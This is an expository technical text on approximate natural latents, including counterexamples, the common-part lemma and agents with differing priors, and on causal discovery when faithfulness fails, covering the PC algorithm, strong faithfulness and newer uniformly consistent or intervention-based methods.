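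### Keeping the mediation error fixed

Lorell's theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so Γ may be a worse mediator than Λ. A commenter wanted a stronger version, in which Γ mediates at least as well as Λ and only the redundancy errors may grow, by at most a constant factor. Another reader posted a counterexample to the stronger version, found by Claude Opus 5.

Take the two fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, and let Λ show X₁ with probability 1% and a blank otherwise. The mediation error is 99% of half a bit, or 0.495 bits, and the total redundancy error is 0.005 bits. A constant Γ has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, so it just misses the requirement. Every other Γ has redundancy errors of at least 0.5 bits in total:

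1. Arrange the four pairs of values in a square, with X₁ choosing the row and X₂ the column.
2. If Γ differs between the two cells of a row, knowing X₁ leaves uncertainty about Γ. A row has probability 1/2 and the uncertainty within it is half a bit, so this adds 0.25 bits. The same is true of columns.
3. The two rows and two columns connect the cells in a ring. If Γ is not constant, it must change at least twice on the way round, so the total is at least 0.5 bits.

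The redundancy error therefore grows by a factor of 100, and showing X₁ more rarely makes the factor arbitrarily large. If Γ is allowed a slightly larger mediation error than Λ, the constant qualifies and the example no longer works.

The example also contradicts the second half of the August 2025 proof, so repairing the resampling theorem alone would not have saved it. Λ depends only on X₁, so one of its redundancy errors is already zero and it needs no resampling. According to the second half, we could then improve Λ and merge its values until it became a function of X₁ with no larger errors. But the only functions of X₁ are a constant and a copy, possibly relabelled, and neither keeps the errors that small. Requiring all probabilities to be positive doesn't help, because the same is true if Λ reports X₁ with a 30% error rate.

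If the mediation error counts w times as much as the redundancy errors, Lorell's theorem gives a factor of 96·w when w is above 1 and 96/w when w is below 1. This example doesn't show whether a single constant works for all weights.

### What the common-part lemma gives

The robust common-part lemma provides a different kind of answer. The following is a derivation from that lemma and its proof, not a published theorem. Write I for I(X₁;X₂), m for the mediation error of Λ, and r for the sum of its redundancy errors. With Λ as its third variable, the lemma states that if r ≤ I/k², there is a W with

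```
H(W|X₁) + H(W|X₂) ≤ I/k       and       I(Λ;X₁X₂|W) ≤ 2I/k
```

It remains to show that W mediates. The chain rule gives

```
I(X₁;X₂|W) ≤ I(X₁;Λ|W) + I(X₁;X₂|ΛW)
           ≤ 2I/k      + m + H(W|X₁)
```

By symmetry, H(W|X₂) could replace H(W|X₁), and the smaller of the two is at most I/(2k). Adding the bounds gives D(W) ≤ m + 3.5·I/k. With k close to √(I/r), this is roughly m + 3.5·√(r·I), so the second term shrinks only as the square root of the redundancy errors. If r is 1% of I, the bound allows the total error to exceed m by about 35% of I.

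The square root is there because the lemma also makes Λ nearly independent of the observables given W, which a deterministic natural latent doesn't require. Without this demand, we can stop at the first non-trivial variable in the lemma's proof. This variable, W₁, comes from a single copy of Λ, and the properties (a) to (c) listed there give

```
H(W₁|X₁)     ≤  I(Λ;X₂|X₁)
H(W₁|X₂)     ≤  I(Λ;X₁|X₂)
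I(X₁;X₂|W₁)  =  I(X₁;X₂|Λ)
```

Each deterministic error is at most the matching stochastic error, so D(W₁) ≤ S(Λ). *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes a function of the observables that has entropy I(Λ;X₁X₂) and shares as much information with each observable as Λ does. The deterministic errors of such a function equal the stochastic errors of Λ, but one may not exist.

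Like the lemma, this result holds only for almost-entropic vectors. For the two bits that disagree 11% of the time, the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.275 bits. Every function of a single pair has a total error of at least 0.5 bits, so none can serve as W₁. But for a long run of independent pairs, some function of the whole run has a total error close to 0.275 bits per pair.

The latent that shows X₁ only 1% of the time illustrates why. A function of one pair can't randomize when it shows X₁, but a function of 1,000 pairs can match the random latent's average errors by showing X₁ for the first ten pairs and ignoring the rest. The version with a fixed mediation error therefore also holds in the limit, although it fails for single draws.

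```
setting                    errors compared         factor
long runs, in the limit    each one separately     1
a single draw              their sum               between 1.948 and 96
a single draw              redundancy errors, at   none
                           equal mediation error
```

Lorell's theorem is therefore about single draws, where one can't average over many repetitions. We cannot use inequalities between entropies to prove that the theorem's constant must exceed 1, because they would also apply to W₁.

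### Two agents with different distributions

All the theorems so far concern one distribution that satisfies some conditions approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) instead considers two agents with slightly different distributions over the same observables, and shows that their natural latents need not carry nearly the same information.

Suppose a channel takes a million random bits X₁ and outputs a million bits X₂. Either the channel works and X₂ = X₁, or it is broken and X₂ is independent of X₁. One agent is almost certain that the channel works, and assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it being broken. A second agent is equally certain that it is broken.

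```
                           first agent          second agent
natural latent             X₁                   a constant
mediation error            0                    about 10⁻⁹ bits
total redundancy error     about 10⁻⁹ bits      0
information about X₁       1,000,000 bits       0
```

The errors are about a billionth of a bit, which is a million bits times a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million bits. In general, for a channel with n bits and a mixing probability of 1/n², the errors are about 1/n and the divergence is about 2·log₂ n, but the latents differ by n bits.

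Whether the distributions are close depends on the standard of comparison. Fifty bits is small relative to the size of the system, but a single use of the channel would almost certainly show which agent was right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions is nearly one bit, its maximum. Some readers of the post saw no problem to fix, because 50 bits of evidence can determine which of two theories is true, and a change of theory should change the concepts that go with it.

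The post suggests making each agent's latent a set of new versions of the observables, each redrawn given the others. Such a latent is always nearly as good as the best one. In the channel example, the two agents' new latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about X₁, but given the same latent value, the agents' predictions about the observables differ by only about 100 bits on average. The post proves a general bound on this difference in predictions, which grows with the number of observables. Another option is to define both latents with respect to a single true distribution, which returns to the setting of the theorems above.

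### Checking a proof about latents

These cases suggest the following checks for anyone who has an exact proof about latents and wants to use it approximately:

- Write each premise and conclusion in bits, and note which distribution each average uses. If the proof replaces a latent, the errors of the new latent are averages under a new distribution, and small errors under the old one don't bound them.
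- Look for steps that depend on which values can occur together, such as taking the common part of two observables or using the intersection rule. A little noise can destroy such a step completely, even if every premise remains nearly true.
- If the proof reduces the problem to small errors, check the ratios of the probabilities as well as their differences. Two probabilities can both go to zero while one stays a thousand times larger than the other.
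- Try the claim on examples that have broken similar ones: noisy copies of a coin, the fire alarm with a very small c, the bit that a latent rarely shows, and the strings that share half their bits.
- Search numerically for large ratios, and allow extreme probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell had seen counterexamples to their resampling theorem in their own searches and put them down to rounding. Gillen spent a day looking for a numerical error before believing his. Arithmetic with enough digits settles the matter, though it is worth confirming the result with a second program, because the first one that Gillen and Harwood used sometimes lost precision without warning.
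- State whether the bound covers the sum of the errors or each error separately. A bound on the sum may allow one of them to get much worse.
- If a lemma provides a variable only in the limit of long runs, check that the conclusion is an inequality between entropies. If it requires an actual variable for each draw, the lemma isn't enough.
- If two agents are involved, check whether the proof gives them the same distribution. A theorem about approximate conditions doesn't cover approximately equal distributions.
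- If a computer has checked the proof, read the formal statement and its definitions. The proof for more than two observables was correct from the start, but what it first proved was not quite what its author had intended.

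## Recovering a graph from measured independences

The bounds so far start from a graph or a list of premises and limit the error in what follows from it. Causal discovery works in the opposite direction. A program measures which variables are independent in a sample and infers a graph whose arrows stand for direct causes. This requires the additional assumption of faithfulness, which means that the distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies.

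If a distribution fits a graph, every d-separation in the graph is an independence in the distribution. If the distribution is also faithful to the graph, then conversely every independence is a d-separation, so one can infer the graph's structure from the data. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) points out that choosing to describe the data by a causal graph already assumes fit, while faithfulness is a further assumption that may be false.

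The best-known algorithm of this kind is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. For each linked pair, look for a set of neighbours given which the two are independent, starting with the empty set. If there is one, delete the link and record the set.
3. Wherever A and C are both linked to B but not to each other, and B is not in the set recorded for A and C, make B a collider: A → B ← C.
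4. Direct any other link for which the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop, and leave the rest undirected.

Step 2 relies on faithfulness because it treats an independence as proof that there is no direct effect. *Causal Discovery as Dialectical Aggregation* (2026) notes that a single false test result at this step can delete a link and mislead the later steps, which never recheck that link.

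### Two effects that nearly cancel

Let X be how much someone exercises, Y how much they eat, and Z how much weight they gain. Exercise burns energy but also makes people hungry:

```
X = noise₁
Y = 0.8·X + noise₂
Z = −0.38·X + 0.5·Y + noise₃
```

The three noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) uses a model of this form to show how faithfulness fails. One unit of exercise directly lowers weight gain by 0.38 but raises it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 through appetite, so the net effect is an increase of only 0.02.

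For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½·log₂(1 − ρ²), and the same formula turns a partial correlation into a conditional mutual information:

```
                     correlation      bits
X and Z                 0.018        0.0002
X and Z given Y        −0.28         0.061
X and Y                 0.62         0.36
X and Y given Z         0.66         0.42
Y and Z                 0.36         0.10
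Y and Z given X         0.45         0.16
```

Suppose PC counts anything below 0.01 bits as independence. It deletes the link between X and Z on the first test and records the empty set. Y is not in that set, so step 3 makes Y a collider and PC returns X → Y ← Z. This graph omits the direct effect of exercise on weight and reverses the arrow from food to weight. It therefore implies that exercise has no effect on weight and that weight affects how much people eat.

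The wrong graph describes the data very well. Its only basis error is I(X;Z), so its Bayes-net error is 0.0002 bits and every independence it implies holds almost exactly. But it fails to predict the effect of a change. It implies that eating less would not affect weight, whereas each unit of food raises weight by 0.5.

A significance test can lead to the same mistake. The usual test statistic is 2n·ln 2 times the estimated mutual information in bits, where n is the sample size. At the 5% level, a test for one correlation therefore accepts independence when the estimate is below about 2.8/n bits. With 1,000 people, the cut-off is 0.0028 bits, and PC returns the wrong graph in about nine samples out of ten. The test needs about 12,000 people to detect the dependence half the time.

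Uhler and colleagues note that knowing the order of the variables would remove the problem. If X comes before Y and Y before Z, one only has to test whether X and Z are independent given Y. They clearly are not, since their conditional mutual information given Y is 0.061 bits.

### Why a guarantee needs strong faithfulness

As long as the net effect isn't exactly zero, the example is faithful. For each faithful distribution, the probability that PC returns a wrong graph goes to zero as the sample grows, which statisticians call pointwise consistency. But the required sample size depends on the net effect, which nobody knows in advance. For any sample size, we can choose a direct effect so close to −0.40 that the data look independent. So no sample size is large enough for all faithful distributions, and PC isn't uniformly consistent.

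This problem also affects methods other than PC. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) reports a theorem by Robins and others that if the time order is unknown, no informative test for the size of a direct effect can be uniformly consistent under faithfulness. For every distribution with one value of the effect, there are distributions arbitrarily close to it in which the effect is very different.

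Zhang and Spirtes therefore strengthen the assumption. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. Under this assumption, the usual algorithms are uniformly consistent without modification for any fixed λ above zero. λ = 0.1 requires every such dependence to exceed 0.007 bits, and λ = 0.01 requires 0.00007 bits. The exercise example satisfies the assumption only for λ below 0.018.

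Strong faithfulness also rules out weak arrows, which seems unnecessary. Zhang and Spirtes' alternative, the k-Constraint, only requires each partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the direct effect between them, so a small correlation must mean a small effect. The algorithms must then sometimes return "no conclusion". *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) weakens strong faithfulness further. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) explains that this version restricts only variables in a triangle but leaves more links undirected. It still applies to exercise, food and weight, which form a triangle, and the correlation of 0.018 is only a twentieth of what the direct effect alone would produce.

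### How much of the parameter space is affected

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if nature draws the coefficients at random. Uhler and colleagues asked how likely near-cancellation is. They drew each coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1, gave every noise term variance 1, and calculated what share of the coefficient values violates λ-strong-faithfulness. For some families of graphs with p variables they derived lower bounds of the form 1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ. The exponent N is p − 1 for a tree and grows like p² for a ring. It grows exponentially when one variable influences p − 2 intermediaries that all influence a last one. For ten variables, the bounds are

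```
graph                                          λ = 0.001    λ = 0.01     λ = 0.1
tree                                              0.9%         9%          61%
ring                                              4.5%        37%          99%
one cause, eight intermediaries, one effect        64%     over 99%     over 99%
```

A tree has only one route between any two variables, so no terms can cancel, and the violations in the first row come only from weak arrows. The graphs in the last row have many routes and many sets to condition on, and each combination is another chance for terms to cancel.

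Random graphs are not much better. In simulations with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly 100% of the graphs had violations at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001. The sampling error of a correlation is about 1/√n, so λ = 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 observations. Most of these small, sparse networks therefore contain some dependence that 10,000 observations can easily miss. Forcing all coefficients to be large greatly reduced violations in trees but hardly reduced them in dense graphs.

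PC doesn't use every partial correlation, so not every violation misleads it. But when Uhler and colleagues counted only violations among directly linked pairs, with conditioning sets of the size PC considers, the share fell only slightly. The figures depend on the coefficients being uniformly distributed, and coefficients concentrated near ±1 would give fewer violations. Real systems could also have more violations than random ones. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, point out that evolution and engineering often produce cancellation that serves a function, as when one gene compensates for the loss of another to keep a third stable.

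### Refuting a graph with one measurement

Approximate implication gives a way to reject a proposed graph, though it can't prevent these mistakes. By the factor-1 theorem for d-separation, no dependence that a graph rules out can exceed the sum of the graph's basis errors. Measuring one such dependence therefore gives a lower limit on that sum.

Suppose last year's records of the music lessons gave basis errors that sum to 0.02 bits. The graph implies that the flu outbreak and the neighbour's nap are independent given who is ill, but this year they share 0.033 bits of information given who is ill. We therefore know, without estimating the basis errors again, that the graph can't fit this year's weeks to within 0.02 bits. Infection between teacher and student doesn't affect this independence, so the errors in the basis statements for the lesson and the nap must sum to at least 0.033 bits.

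Estimates of mutual information are too high on average. With only 100 weeks of data, chance alone would produce about 0.03 bits here, so the lower end of a confidence interval should exceed the limit. The basis errors must come from a separate source, such as earlier data or a stated tolerance. If we compute both sides from the same complete table, the inequality always holds, because the table is itself a distribution.

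Measured independences can refute a graph but can't confirm it. In the exercise example, the 0.061 bits between X and Z given Y refute the graph X → Y → Z at any tolerance below that. But the 0.0002 bits between X and Z don't confirm that the link is absent, since the direct effect is −0.38. A small error shows only that the distribution nearly fits a graph, and very different graphs can fit the same distribution. For undirected graphs, one can't even refute the graph after checking only the missing edges, because small errors there don't limit the errors in the other independences the graph implies.

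### Test results that contradict each other

*Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with education, race, occupation and income. In one simulated sample, tests indicated that occupation is independent of income, independent of education given income, and dependent on education. No graph or distribution satisfies all three, because the first two imply that occupation and education are independent. This implication is the opening case of the theory, with factor 1.

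The estimates behind such results need not conflict, since the contradiction may appear only when the program classifies each estimate as an independence or a dependence. With a cut-off of 0.01 bits, for example, two estimates of 0.008 count as independences and a third of 0.015 counts as a dependence, even though 0.015 is less than the sum of the first two.

Most algorithms ignore conflicts among their test results. Russo and colleagues found that the graphs from majority-PC, a variant of PC for small samples, agreed with all of the algorithm's own test results in only 80 of 400 runs. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) argues that researchers should report how many test results a method disregarded to reach a consistent set.

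Russo and colleagues' program, OptABA-PC, weights each test result by its p-value and discards the set of results with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves the rest consistent. In the example, 5 of the 14 results were wrong. The program discarded three of these and no correct ones, and recovered all three arrows of the true graph. An earlier program, which discards the weakest results one by one, got one arrow right. On seven benchmarks with five to eight variables, OptABA-PC's F1 score (which combines the share of reported links that are right with the share of true links found) was 0.03 to 0.31 higher than the earlier program's, but majority-PC and a score-based method were often more accurate still. A graph can be consistent with the retained results and still be wrong. OptABA-PC would accept the wrong graph in the exercise example because the test results there don't conflict.

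### Methods that assume less

Score-based methods compare whole graphs, rewarding fit and penalising extra arrows. According to *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026), they typically assume only that the true graph is the sparsest one that fits, which is strictly weaker than assuming faithfulness when there are no hidden variables. This weaker assumption still fails if the two effects of exercise cancel exactly, because the wrong graph then fits with two arrows, one fewer than the true graph.

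*Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) limits false claims instead of trying to recover the whole graph. In one of its examples, X₁ influences X₂ and X₃, which both influence X₄, X₂ also influences X₃, and all the effects of X₁ on X₄ cancel. PC finds X₁ ⟂ X₄, stops testing that pair, and wrongly makes X₂ and X₃ colliders. The paper's algorithm, m-conservative PC, keeps testing and finds that X₁ ⟂ X₄ also holds given X₂ and X₃. This suggests that X₂ and X₃ are not colliders, so the algorithm marks the directions as ambiguous. No method could do better from these data, because a graph with the two colliders and suitable coefficients produces the same distribution.

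The algorithm first learns an undirected graph and then takes its conditioning sets from variables within m steps of the pair. For linear Gaussian models, Jahn and colleagues prove that the expected share of false discoveries is at most (Δ + 1)·α + p, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours of any variable, α is the significance level, and p is the probability that the undirected graph misses an edge. With Δ = 3 and α = p = 0.01, the limit is 5%. The faithfulness assumption weakens as m grows and eventually disappears, but by then the algorithm runs every possible test, or 11,520 for ten variables.

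In simulations of three cancellation examples, PC and two other standard methods made false discoveries, while m-conservative PC made almost none. On random models its accuracy was similar to theirs, though it often left many edge directions ambiguous. The guarantee also covers less than it may seem to, because a discovery counts as false only if the learned graph implies a dependence that the true graph rules out. In the exercise example the true graph rules out no dependence, so the algorithm can return X → Y ← Z without making a false discovery.

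Faithfulness can fail without any cancelling paths. If X and Y are fair coin tosses and Z records whether they differ, with a 5% chance of error, then Z is independent of each toss but shares 0.71 bits of information with the pair. PC immediately deletes both links to Z. Hourican and Quax (2026), in *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness*, allow a link if two variables are dependent either on their own or jointly with a third. They added a noisy copy of Z and drew 20 samples of 10,000 observations. Changing only one of two deletion steps in a learning algorithm never recovered both links. Changing both steps recovered them in all 20 samples, but also added about one false link per sample.

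A second method by Hourican and Quax returns every graph that meets their assumptions. For the tosses with a 10% chance of error, it found all three possible graphs in 42 of 50 samples. On an ordinary chain of four variables, where faithfulness holds, PC did better, succeeding 49 times in 50 compared with 42 for this method. The search also scales badly. None of the 400 runs with 12 or 20 variables had finished when the experiment ended.

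Mazaheri and colleagues use experiments to find the links, whereas most methods use them only to direct links found by independence tests. They assume that changing a variable affects any other variable it reaches by exactly one directed path, even when the experimenter holds further variables fixed. In the exercise example, changing exercise alone hardly affects weight, but it does change how much people eat, and changing how much they eat changes their weight. Exercise is therefore a possible cause of weight gain. The experimenter then fixes how much people eat and changes exercise again, and weight gain falls by 0.38 per unit of exercise. The strong version of the assumption only requires each coefficient to be at least λ in size, so the example satisfies it up to λ = 0.38.

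On simulated networks with 10 variables and about 25 arrows, the new method produced graphs that differed from the true ones in about 4 places when it used strong interventions on any number of variables at once. In a separate test with cancelling paths, it recovered most of the structure, while two methods that rely on independence tests made 15 to 19 errors. The new method had no advantage when the interventions were weak. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that experimenters can fully control several variables at once, which is more realistic for genes in a cell culture than for people's diets.
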